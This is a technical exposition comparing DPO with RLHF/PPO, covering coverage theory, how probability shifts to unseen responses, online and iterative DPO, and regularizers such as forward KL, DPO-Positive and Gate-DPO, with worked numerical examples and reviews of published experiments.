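The DPO loss is zero whenever response 2 has zero probability and response 1 doesn't, so response 3 can have probability 0.9. RLHF can't produce this policy because it multiplies each reference probability by the finite factor $e^{r/\beta}$, and response 3's reference probability is zero.

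The example still holds when the DPO loss has an exact minimum. With a single label, the loss only approaches its lowest value, but with the running example's three-to-one labels and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy $(0.1, 0.0000017, 0.9)$ minimizes it exactly, and RLHF still can't produce that policy.

### The difference depends on an exact zero

A softmax policy never gives a response exactly zero probability. If the reference is changed to $(0.4995, 0.4995, 0.001)$, RLHF at $\beta = 0.1$ produces that same DPO policy when the reward model scores response 3 about 0.84 higher than response 1. The labels don't constrain response 3's score.

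In general, if the reference policy covers every response, any policy $\pi$ that also covers every response is the unique RLHF optimum for the reward $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If $\pi$ minimizes the DPO loss, that reward minimizes the reward model's loss. The two methods therefore have the same solutions when nothing restricts the rewards. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a related result, that RLHF and DPO agree if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions and training reaches the optimum. Their result holds for any number of pairs and any coverage.

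So the strict half of the theorem can't explain why PPO might beat DPO on a language model. But in practice, a reward model's scores usually stay within some range. Suppose the reference gives response 3 a probability of $10^{-30}$. For PPO to raise that probability to 0.9, the reward model would have to score response 3 about 7.1 higher than response 1. A reward model with scores between −1 and 1 can't produce a gap that large, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit.

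### Coverage and bounded rewards

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this into a theory of when each method succeeds. They assume that both responses in each pair come from the reference policy and that true rewards are bounded. They measure coverage by the largest value of $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over all responses, and define two conditions:

- **Global coverage:** this ratio is at most $C_{\text{glo}}$ for every possible policy. A policy may put all its probability on one response, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is one divided by the smallest reference probability.
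- **Local coverage:** the ratio is at most $C_\varepsilon$ for every policy whose KL divergence from the reference is at most $\varepsilon$.

If the implicit reward of a DPO policy has a mean squared error of $\delta$ on responses drawn from the reference policy, then under global coverage the policy falls short of the best possible value of the RLHF objective by at most the order of $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\delta}$. Without global coverage, there is no guarantee. For example, suppose the reference policy is $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Starting from the best policy, lowering the implicit rewards of responses 1 and 2 by 0.01 shrinks both probabilities by 9.5% and moves the lost probability to response 3. Because the reference policy gives response 3 zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO.

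For RLHF they assume that the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. Its optimal policy then satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{\hat r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z \;\le\; \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

because $\hat r(y)/\beta$ is at most $R'/\beta$, and $Z$, the reference's average of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, is at least $e^{-R'/\beta}$. Averaging over the policy's responses gives a KL divergence of at most $2R'/\beta$, so local coverage within that distance is enough. The rest of the proof bounds the policy's shortfall by the reward model's errors on the responses of the best policy and of the trained policy. The reward model learned from the reference's responses, and the coverage constant limits how much larger its errors can be on the other two distributions. The shortfall is then at most of the order of $C_\varepsilon\sqrt{\delta}$, where $\delta$ is now the reward model's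 error.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also fails in their counterexample if the reward model can give response 3 an unlimited score. They defend the assumption that scores are bounded by pointing out that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards, which has no natural equivalent for DPO's log-ratios.

Their negative result for DPO again needs a reference probability of exactly zero. For a softmax reference, both conditions hold, and only the size of the constants matters. The local constant is little better than the global one. Suppose the reference gives some string a probability of $10^{-200}$, so that $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $10^{200}$. A policy that writes this string 4% of the time and otherwise copies the reference has a KL divergence of only about 18. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the allowed divergence is 20, so the local constant is at least $4 \times 10^{198}$.

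The displayed inequality gives a more useful guarantee than the KL bound because it holds for each response separately. With the same numbers, RLHF can't make any response more than $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times more likely than it was under the reference. A string with probability $10^{-30}$ stays below $10^{-21}$, which rules out most gibberish. The inequality does little to prevent plausible bad answers. If the reference writes answers of some bad type 1% of the time, and the reward model scores all of them one point higher than everything else, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ writes them 99.6% of the time.

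### When the unseen response is the right one

A shift toward unseen responses isn't always a failure. Song and colleagues describe a policy whose logits are linear in two features, with response 1 at $(1, 0)$, response 2 at $(0.5, 0.5)$ and response 3 at $(0, 1)$. The data compares only responses 1 and 2. Response 2 lies halfway between the other two, so learning how much better it is than response 1 is enough to learn how much better response 3 is than response 1.

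The example as printed gives the true reward weights as 10 and 1, which would make response 3 the worst. The argument works only if the weights are swapped, which gives the three responses rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. With a uniform reference policy and unlimited labels, DPO at $\beta = 1$ then gives them probabilities of 0.0001, 0.011 and 0.989. The response preferred in the data loses nearly all its probability, even though the policy is exactly the RLHF optimum.

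They saw the same pattern in a simulation with 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 pairs drawn from the first 50 responses. DPO and online reinforcement learning both lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best response, which was not in any pair. In another simulation, they removed the features so that comparisons carried no information about the other responses. DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses, whose rewards were random. As with the 8-by-8 grid, plain gradient descent on separate logits can't produce this rise when the logits start equal, so the run must have started from unequal logits or used a different optimizer.

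For both a reward model and DPO, whether the shift helps or hurts therefore depends on how the features represent the unseen responses.

### Safety training with DPO and PPO

Xu and colleagues tested how much the source of the pairs matters on SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 expert comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. If both responses were safe, they preferred the more helpful one, and otherwise the safer one. They started from Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, so the model had not learned to write like the responses in the pairs. Models that took no part in training scored the results:

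| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca fine-tuning only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
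| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |

Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised the safety rate by 16.4 points. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a smaller mismatch between the model's own text and the preference pairs. Part of the gain probably came from the fine-tuning itself, since imitating safe responses makes a model safer before DPO begins. Their benchmark table lists a fine-tuned Llama 2 with a safety rate of 52.1%, and if DPO started from this model, about 10 of the 16 points were already there before DPO.

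The effect of filtering is consistent with the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, in which DPO did the most damage when the paired responses were similar. Removing the pairs in which both responses were safe also cut helpfulness sharply, but those were the only pairs whose labels rewarded helpfulness.

In iterative DPO, the model writes new responses, a learned reward model picks the winners and losers, and the latest model becomes the reference for the next round. From the same starting point, one round of training on the model's own responses gave a safety rate of 86.7%, compared with 71.8% for training on the original pairs. The labels changed along with the responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of fresh samples. Helpfulness stayed far below PPO's through all four rounds. Iterative DPO and PPO both used a learned reward model and the model's own responses, so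 these can't explain PPO's lead in helpfulness.

DPO did even worse on programming tasks. On CodeContest, a set of competition problems, a fine-tuned Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% of the test problems when it could write 1,000 programs for each and submit ten. PPO raised this to 22.4%. After DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, the model solved none and often wrote meaningless code. Iterative DPO reached 3.2%. Test cases decided which programs were correct, so an unreliable reward model can't explain DPO's poor results.

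But PPO's results depended heavily on how it was implemented. On the introductory problems of APPS, another programming benchmark, the fine-tuned model solved 38.6%, iterative DPO 34.2% and PPO 44.4%. PPO used three refinements: normalized advantages (estimates of how much better a response did than expected), much larger batches and a slowly updated reference model. Without them, PPO solved only 18.0%, well below iterative DPO.

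### Fresh samples, old preferences

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cautions that no theorem guarantees a higher expected reward when the DPO loss falls, but points out that the loss accepts pairs from any source. Developers can therefore run DPO "online", on pairs that the current policy has just written. Swamy and colleagues used online DPO to make a much cleaner comparison than PPO against DPO.

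They trained Pythia models on the Reddit summaries, using the same optimizer, settings, starting model and number of updates for online and offline training. For online training, they first trained a reward model on the human preferences used in offline DPO. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, and the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries under the reward model became the new pair. GPT-4o preferred the summaries from online training, and the result held across three random seeds. Online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO more than a second pass over the original pairs did.

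This is surprising because the reward model computed the new labels from the old ones, so they add no information about what people want. But the new pairs change which policies have a low loss, because they link responses that the policy is likely to write and that the original pairs may have left unconnected.

In the running example, suppose training has reached the bad solution that gives response 3 a probability of 0.99 and response 1 a probability of 0.01. A batch of 25 samples contains response 1 about 22% of the time. If the reward model scores response 1 higher, training on the new pair lowers the probability of response 3, which training on the human labels never did. If the reward model wrongly scores response 3 higher, the same procedure removes response 1's remaining probability.

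Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap:

| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it as the whole story |
|---|---|
| Online training stays closer to the reference | The gap remained with the same regularizer in both versions |
| Extra samples make optimization easier | Nearly tripling the online data barely raised the win rate |
| Reward models benefit more from varied data | Online DPO still improved the offline model when all the original pairs came from one policy |

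The regularizer was the same DPO loss in both versions, so it acted on likely responses only when the pairs were fresh. The first row therefore doesn't show that regularizing on the policy's own samples is useless. Swamy and colleagues also cite experiments in which adding an explicit KL penalty on fresh samples improved DPO, though it still performed worse than full online training.

The reward models did differ in how well they generalized. A standard reward model, which gives a whole response one score, was more accurate on held-out human preferences than a reward built from a policy's token probabilities. DPO's implicit reward was the least accurate of the three. The ranking was the same when each model had to choose the best of many new summaries.

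Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a model can learn to judge from fewer examples. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose new summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which supports this explanation indirectly. They claim only that they found less evidence against it than against the other explanations.

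*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, found the opposite result for online training. It used one external reward model, Skywork, to label 16 responses per prompt for both offline and online DPO. Offline DPO improved on the baseline by about 0.6 points within 200 updates and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline and varied more. The paper attributes this to online training repeatedly rewarding whatever the reward model overrates. It did not test this explanation separately, but the same mechanism could strengthen response 3 in the running example. The offline version also trained on the model's own generations, so it may already have had much of the benefit of using familiar text.

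### Which model is too weak?

These mixed results make more sense once we ask whether the reward model or the policy is the weaker link. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out the answer for unlimited preference data drawn from the reference policy:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | RLHF and DPO both reach it | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
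| **Policy can't** | RLHF does at least as well as DPO | Either may win |

Gopalan and colleagues' one-parameter policy falls in the lower left cell. Fresh samples don't necessarily help there. Shi, Song and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective close to RLHF's. In the lower right cell, if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

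They tested this on GPT-2 Large, using an existing harmlessness model to stand in for people's true preferences. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. As the theory predicts, RLHF did better than online DPO when the policy was weak and worse when the reward model was weak.

They also argue that a reward model is easier to learn than a DPO policy when data is limited. Suppose a response has two tokens, and its quality depends on a few features of the first token and on one feature of the two tokens together. A reward model can learn just these features. A DPO policy chooses the first token before the second, so its logit for the first token must also reflect how good the likely continuations are. That value depends on which continuations the reference model tends to produce, and it may involve every feature.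 If $k$ of the first token's $d$ features matter, the weight on the joint feature is known and there are $n$ preference pairs, the reward model's error can shrink like $k \log d / n$, while DPO's can't shrink faster than $d/n$. With 100 relevant features out of 10,000, the DPO rate is about eleven times larger, ignoring constants.

The proof holds only for a reward model whose training limits the number of features it may use, which is hard to do efficiently. The proven error bound for a practical alternative shrinks only like $\sqrt{k \log d/n}$. The lower bound on DPO's error requires at least about $d^2$ pairs, and with that much data the practical method's bound is no longer below it. The proof also covers only error on the compared pairs, so it doesn't establish that a reward model judges unseen responses better. In a matching experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, reward models did outperform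 DPO's implicit rewards as the data became scarcer.

### What repeated retraining does

Developers can do without a reward model's estimates by asking people to judge fresh responses in every round. Chen and colleagues study this case for IPO with a fixed list of responses and unlimited labels. Each round then has a unique solution, but the sequence of solutions can still go wrong.

In their model, developers choose how much of the last round to carry over. The new reference policy is proportional to $\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}$, where $\pi_t$ is the current policy, so $\alpha = 0$ keeps the original reference and $\alpha = 1$ replaces it. A fraction $\lambda$ of the sampled responses comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. If $\mu_t$ is the resulting mixture and $\tau$ the KL weight, the next policy is

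$$\pi_{t+1,i} \;\propto\; \pi_{t,i}^{\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{ref},i}^{1-\alpha}\; \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_j \mu_{t,j}P_{ij}\Big)$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that people prefer response $i$ to response $j$.

Preferences that form a cycle can make the policy oscillate. Suppose response 1 beats response 2, response 2 beats response 3 and response 3 beats response 1, each 80% of the time. Let $\tau = 0.1$, keep an even reference throughout and take every sample from the current policy:

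| Round | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Each round favors whatever beats the last round's favorite. If responses win 50% plus $a$ of the time around the cycle, Chen and colleagues prove that the even policy is unstable when

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\tau^2} > 1$$

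Here the left side is 3. Drawing half the samples from a fixed even source lowers it to 0.75, and a policy that starts close enough to the even split then converges to it. For arbitrary preferences, they also prove that the process always converges if $\alpha$ and $\lambda/\tau$ are small enough.

Without cycles, the policy can still lose all variety. Suppose people prefer the first of two responses 60% of the time, and again let $\tau = 0.1$. One round from an even reference gives the first response a probability of 73%, and with a fixed reference it stays there. If each new policy becomes the next reference, every round multiplies the odds by $e$, and after ten rounds they are about 22,000 to 1. With a compromise of $\alpha = 0.9$, the odds approach the same value. The repeated updates turn a mild majority preference into near certainty, though they don't shift the policy toward bad text,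 since the favored response is the more popular one.

On-policy sampling can sharpen the policy even within one round. Suppose two good responses compete with many bad ones. If 90% of the samples are bad, both good responses win nearly every comparison, so their average win rates hardly differ. With Bradley-Terry rewards of 1 and 0 for the good responses and −4 for the bad ones, IPO then makes the better response 1.4 times as likely as the other good one. If 90% of the samples are good, IPO makes it 8 times as likely.

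Chen and colleagues simulated these updates on preferences built from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. They kept 118 sets of four responses whose preferences form a cycle, and 4,924 with a consistent ranking in which preferences are stronger between responses ranked further apart. Over 3,000 rounds, a larger $\alpha$ or $\lambda/\tau$ produced stronger oscillations in the sets with cycles and less varied policies in the ranked sets. The simulation applies the formula above and trains no language model. The cycles are also partly artificial, because a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness or correctness, decided each comparison.

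Their analysis of DPO leads to the same qualitative conclusions. Xu and colleagues replaced the reference after every round of their iterative DPO, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, the setting most prone to collapse. They ran only four rounds and measured safety and helpfulness, but not the variety of the answers.

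## Which additions to the loss prevent the shift, and what do they cost?

When many policies tie for the lowest DPO loss, even a tiny extra term in the loss can decide between them. In the running example, the reference policy is $(0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$, $\beta$ is 0.1, and three of four labels prefer response 1 to response 2. The DPO loss fixes the ratio of $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ at 59,049 to 1. If $u$ is the probability of response 3, which nobody compared, the best policies are

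$$\pi = \big((1-u)\,q_1,\; (1-u)\,q_2,\; u\big), \qquad q_1 = \tfrac{59{,}049}{59{,}050}, \quad q_2 = \tfrac{1}{59{,}050}$$

If we add another term with weight $\varepsilon$ and let $\varepsilon$ shrink toward zero, the DPO loss still fixes the ratio, and the added term determines only $u$.

If the term rewards a high probability for the winner, it equals $-\log \pi_1 = -\log(1-u) - \log q_1$. This grows with $u$, so the best value is $u = 0$.

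The forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, equals $-0.8\log(1-u) - 0.2\log u$ plus a constant. Its derivative is $0.8/(1-u) - 0.2/u$, which is zero at $u = 0.2$.

The penalty in RLHF is the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which here equals

$$(1-u)\big[\log(1-u) + c\big] + u\log\frac{u}{0.2}, \qquad c = q_1\log\frac{q_1}{0.4} + q_2\log\frac{q_2}{0.4} \approx 0.916$$

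Setting the derivative to zero gives $u/(1-u) = 0.2\,e^c \approx 0.5$, so $u$ is about one third.

| Added term | $\pi_1$ | $\pi_2$ | $\pi_3$ | Implicit reward of response 1 | Implicit reward of response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's likelihood | 1.000 | 0.000017 | 0 | 0.092 | $-\infty$ |
| KL from reference to policy | 0.800 | 0.000014 | 0.200 | 0.069 | 0 |
| KL from policy to reference | 0.667 | 0.000011 | 0.333 | 0.051 | 0.051 |

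The last column gives the assumption behind each term. With the likelihood term, an unseen response counts as infinitely bad, while forward KL leaves it as likely as it was before training. Reverse KL gives it the same implicit reward as the winner, because the winner has nearly all the probability left in the compared pair and the penalty spreads the increase evenly.

None of these assumptions depends on how good response 3 is. Suppose it is two responses, a good one with a reference probability of 0.15 and a bad one with 0.05. The likelihood term reduces both probabilities to zero. Forward KL keeps them at 0.15 and 0.05, and reverse KL raises them to 0.25 and 0.083, so under either KL term the bad response remains a third as likely as the good one.

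The likelihood term and forward KL differ much more when responses are long. Before DPO training, a model summarizing a Reddit post puts nearly all its probability on summaries that aren't in the data. If each summary had its own logit, the likelihood term would move all of that probability to the few summaries that won a comparison, so the model would memorize them. Forward KL would keep almost all the probability on the unseen summaries, in the same proportions as before.

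A vanishing weight is useful for the calculation but not for training, because the pull on $u$ is proportional to the weight. With a larger weight $\gamma$ on forward KL, $u$ stays at 0.2, but the ratio between the compared responses falls from 59,049 to about 7,700 at $\gamma = 0.01$ and to about 18 at $\gamma = 0.05$. Keeping the model near the reference also makes it fit the labels less closely.

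### A worst-case argument for both the likelihood term and forward KL

The likelihood term and forward KL also follow from pessimism, the principle of choosing the policy that does best under the least favorable reward function that still fits the data. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) used this principle in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* to derive a supervised term, which trains the model to imitate given responses, and Fisch and colleagues used it to derive forward KL.

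Both papers measure a policy's reward relative to that of a baseline $\mu$ and solve

$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big\}$$

where $r$ ranges over the rewards that fit the preferences. In the running example, the unknown reward $r_3$ enters this expression as $r_3(\pi_3 - \mu_3)$. If the policy gives response 3 more probability than the baseline does, a very low $r_3$ makes the result as bad as we like. If it gives less, a very high $r_3$ does the same. The only safe choice is $\pi_3 = \mu_3$. With the reference policy as baseline, that is 0.2, and with the winning responses as baseline it is 0.

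The general derivation takes two steps. For a fixed $r$, the best policy $\pi_r$ reaches a value of $\beta\log Z$ before the baseline's reward is subtracted. The formula for the implicit reward says that $\beta \log Z = r(y) - \beta\log(\pi_r(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ for every response $y$. Averaging this over the baseline's responses and subtracting $\mathbb{E}_\mu[r]$ leaves

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

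If $\mu$ is the reference policy, this extra term is $\beta$ times the forward KL divergence. If $\mu$ is the distribution of winners, it is the negative log-likelihood of the winners, up to a constant. Both versions train the model by ordinary imitation and differ only in whose text it imitates.

The derivation takes the maximum over policies first and the minimum over rewards second, which reverses the order in the problem. This is valid if the set of rewards contains every weighted average of its members, but it can fail for a short list of rewards. Fisch and colleagues state their Theorem 2 for such a list. According to the theorem, the pessimistic optimum is the policy closest to the reference in forward KL among those that are optimal for one of the listed rewards. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference, $\beta$ is 1, and the list contains the rewards $(1, 0)$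 and $(0, 1)$. Any move away from the reference lowers the expected reward under one of the two, so the pessimistic optimum is $(0.5, 0.5)$. The theorem would instead give $(0.73, 0.27)$ or $(0.27, 0.73)$.

### Imitating the winners

Liu, Lu and colleagues add a weighted negative log-likelihood of the winners to the DPO loss. They prove that the resulting policy falls short of any target policy by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ preference pairs, provided that the data covers the target. The data doesn't have to cover other policies, because pessimism keeps the learner away from them. In their experiments, the method scored higher than plain DPO on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0.

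Meta's developers also added the imitation term, with a weight of 0.2, when they trained Llama 3 with DPO, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Razin and colleagues tried it in their refusal experiment, but filtering out pairs with high CHES scores worked better. Shi, Land and colleagues found that the models that gave preferred responses the highest probability didn't write the best answers, as we would expect if imitation also makes other good responses less likely.

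Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) proposed a milder version, DPO-Positive, in *Smaug*. It changes the margin to

$$\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) - \lambda\beta\,\max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)}\right)$$

The last term is zero when the winner is at least as likely as it was under the reference policy. In the running example with only the label for response 1, any policy with $\pi_1 \geq 0.4$ avoids the penalty, so response 3 can have any probability from 0 to nearly 0.6. A policy with a smaller $\pi_1$ can still reach a low loss by making the loser even less likely, so the probability of response 3 can exceed 0.6.

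For long responses, the penalty constrains the unseen responses even less. If a winning summary has a probability of $2 \times 10^{-17}$, keeping it there puts almost no limit on how the rest of the probability is distributed. The penalty can still block the decline that shared tokens cause, which was the paper's main concern.

DPO-Positive can also block improvements. When a prompt has two preferred responses from different pairs and one is slightly better, the RLHF solution makes the other less likely, but DPO-Positive penalizes that decrease.

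Pal and colleagues used DPO-Positive to train Smaug-72B, the first open model to average more than 80% on a Hugging Face leaderboard. That score also reflects the model they started from and their new preference data, so it doesn't measure the benefit of the penalty alone.

### Giving the loser less weight

Another approach is to count the loser less than the winner. Hejna and colleagues do this with a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, in a regularizer they adapted from earlier work on learning from preferences. For single actions, their loss is

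$$-\log\sigma\big(\alpha \log\pi(y_w) - \lambda\,\alpha\log\pi(y_l)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ plays the role of $\beta$ and there is no reference policy. The expression inside $\sigma$ can be split into two parts:

$$\lambda\,\alpha\big[\log\pi(y_w) - \log\pi(y_l)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\alpha\log\pi(y_w)$$

The regularizer's first part is a preference margin. Its second part rewards a high probability for the winning response, so it is an implicit likelihood term.

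Hejna and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ in their main robot experiments. With these values and a single label preferring response 1 to response 2, the policy $(0.80, 0.000014, 0.20)$ has a loss of 0.460, while $(0.01, 0.00000017, 0.99)$ has a loss of 0.546. Without the factor $\lambda$, the two policies would have the same loss.

But training can also make up the difference by lowering the loser's probability further. The policy $(0.01, 0.000000002, 0.99)$ also has a loss of about 0.460, and the loss approaches zero along policies that keep 99% of the probability on response 3. The regularizer gives different losses to policies with the same ratio of winner to loser, but without conflicting labels it doesn't rule out bad solutions.

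With the three-to-one labels, the regularizer prevents the shift. Raising the probabilities of both compared responses by the same factor always lowers the loss, so response 3's probability ends at zero. However, the regularizer also weakens the learned preference, reducing the best ratio of response 1's probability to response 2's from 59,049 to about 340.

Their guarantee, Proposition 2, compares two pairs of behavior segments under one fixed policy. If the pairs have the same ordinary loss, the one with the more probable winner has the lower regularized loss. But we need to compare two policies on the same pair. The same algebra provides that comparison when the policies have equal margins, but not when their margins differ, as they do in the example above.

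Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. With 20,000 behavior segments and 10,000 comparisons between them, it beat earlier methods on five of the six when the policy received the robot's state directly. They also tried an imitation term and a version with a reference policy, and kept the factor $\lambda$ because it performed best. They measured how often the robot succeeded, so the results don't show how much probability the policy gave unseen actions.

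These policies also work differently from a language model. Each one outputs a single action $p$ with fixed random noise around it, and the log-probability of a recorded action $a$ is $-(p-a)^2$ in one dimension. Suppose the winning action is 1 and the losing action is 0. Without the factor, the margin is proportional to $p^2 - (p-1)^2 = 2p - 1$, so the loss always improves as $p$ grows and the policy moves arbitrarily far from both recorded actions. With the factor, the best action is

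$$p = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$ this is 2, so the winner is halfway between the loser and this point. The regularizer therefore limits the extrapolation to a finite amount, but the policy's most likely action is still outside the data.

DPO-Shift, a 2025 method by Yang, Jiang and colleagues, applies the same idea to DPO's log-ratios. Like Hejna and colleagues' factor, its weight on the losing response is the same for all pairs.

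### Closing the gate on unlikely losers

Mouiche and Bahi argue that losers do most of their damage once they are already very unlikely, so their method, Gate-DPO, gives each loser its own weight. The margin becomes $\hat r(y_w) - g\,\hat r(y_l)$, with

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - \tau)\big)$$

Here $s$ summarizes how likely the loser's tokens are under the current policy. One version uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, with a threshold $\tau$ of 0.10. The gate $g$ is fully open if the mean is 0.3 and falls to 0.08 if the mean is 0.05. The other version uses the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, with a threshold of 0.005, and never lowers $g$ below 0.44.

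In a tabular policy, the gated update lowers the logit of each unseen response in proportion to $(1-g)$ times its probability, whereas standard DPO doesn't change these logits. As the gate closes, the method therefore gradually becomes imitation of the winner, and it treats good and bad unseen responses alike. Training also holds $g$ constant when computing each gradient, so it doesn't follow the exact gradient of the gated loss. Mouiche and Bahi don't prove anything about the total probability of unseen responses.

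They compared several methods on Pythia-410M and dialogue preferences. Cal-DPO, by Xiao and colleagues, adds a penalty that pulls the winner's and the loser's implicit rewards toward separate fixed targets. All values are changes in average log-probability:

| Method | Winner minus loser | Winners | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
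| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

DPO-Shift behaved almost exactly like DPO in this test, so a uniformly smaller weight on the loser may do little in practice. Cal-DPO came close to Gate-DPO without a gate, which suggests that any way of controlling each response's level is enough. Every method that kept the winners from falling far reduced the separation between winners and losers by about 40% or more compared with DPO.

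"Unrelated responses" are a few chosen texts, such as answers to other questions. They lost much less probability under Gate-DPO, but the measurements don't show which responses gained probability. On UltraFeedback, the log-probability of the same model's winners fell by 7.33 under DPO but rose by 11.82 with the gate, making them about 136,000 times as likely as before training. The behavior of Shi, Land and colleagues' models suggests that such a large gain could reduce quality.

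Mouiche and Bahi also had two GPT models judge the answers to 30 held-out prompts. The gated version beat its ungated counterpart in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. With 30 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, so the lower results are weak evidence by themselves. The consistency is stronger evidence, although the 32 comparisons reuse the same prompts and models.

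The threshold $\tau$ needs tuning. When the gate was combined with training that first imitated both responses, $\tau$ was set to 0.03 for the geometric mean. At that setting, the gate hardly ever closed on Pythia-410M, and the winners still fell by 5.42.

### Distilling a reward model into the policy

Fisch and colleagues bring back an explicit reward model without reinforcement learning. They train it on the preference pairs and then fit the policy's implicit rewards to its scores:

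$$\mathbb{E}_{(y_1,y_2)\sim\rho}\Big[\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2) - \hat r(y_1) + \hat r(y_2)\big)^2\Big]$$

This step needs no labels, so $\rho$ can be any distribution over pairs of responses. By their Theorem 1, if $\rho$ covers every possible pair and $r$ is the true reward, the best unrestricted policy is exactly the RLHF optimum. The true reward doesn't have to follow the Bradley-Terry model.

The theorem depends on that coverage. Fisch and colleagues call it natural to reuse the preference pairs for distillation. Each compared pair then has a finite target, so the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's no longer grows without bound. But the loss still depends only on differences within those pairs, so it constrains the probability of an unseen response no more than before. Their Proposition 6 gives the loser's optimal probability under distillation, but it holds the winner's probability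 fixed and so doesn't address this problem.

Adding unlabeled responses, scored by a reward model, would remove the shift. If developers add the pair of responses 1 and 3 to the running example, the reward model's score for response 3 determines the probability the policy gives that response. That score is an extrapolation, so any error in it carries over to the policy.

The squared loss resembles IPO's, but distillation handles redundant comparisons better. Suppose annotators prefer response 3 to response 2 and response 2 to response 1. IPO sets a target gap of 1 for each pair, which puts response 3 two units above response 1. If someone adds a label that response 3 beats response 1, IPO sets a target of 1 for that gap too. The best compromise shrinks the gap from 2 to 1.33, so more evidence for the same ranking weakens the preference. The differences between a reward model's scores always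 add up, so distillation doesn't have this conflict.

A reward model can be wrong, and Fisch and colleagues therefore add the forward KL term from their pessimistic argument. They also apply that term directly to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

This is the tie-breaker that keeps response 3 at 0.2, and it gives DPO a finite solution even without conflicting labels. With one label in the running example and $\gamma = 0.01$, the best ratio is still extreme, at $24^{10}$, or about $6 \times 10^{13}$.

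The KL term is an average over responses that developers have to sample from the reference policy. In their theoretical analysis, Fisch and colleagues use the compared responses instead. With only one pair per prompt, the term becomes $-\log\pi(y_w) - \log\pi(y_l)$, which is lowest when unseen responses have zero probability. Using fresh samples from the reference avoids this, but with only a few samples per prompt, the probabilities of most responses still depend on how the network generalizes.

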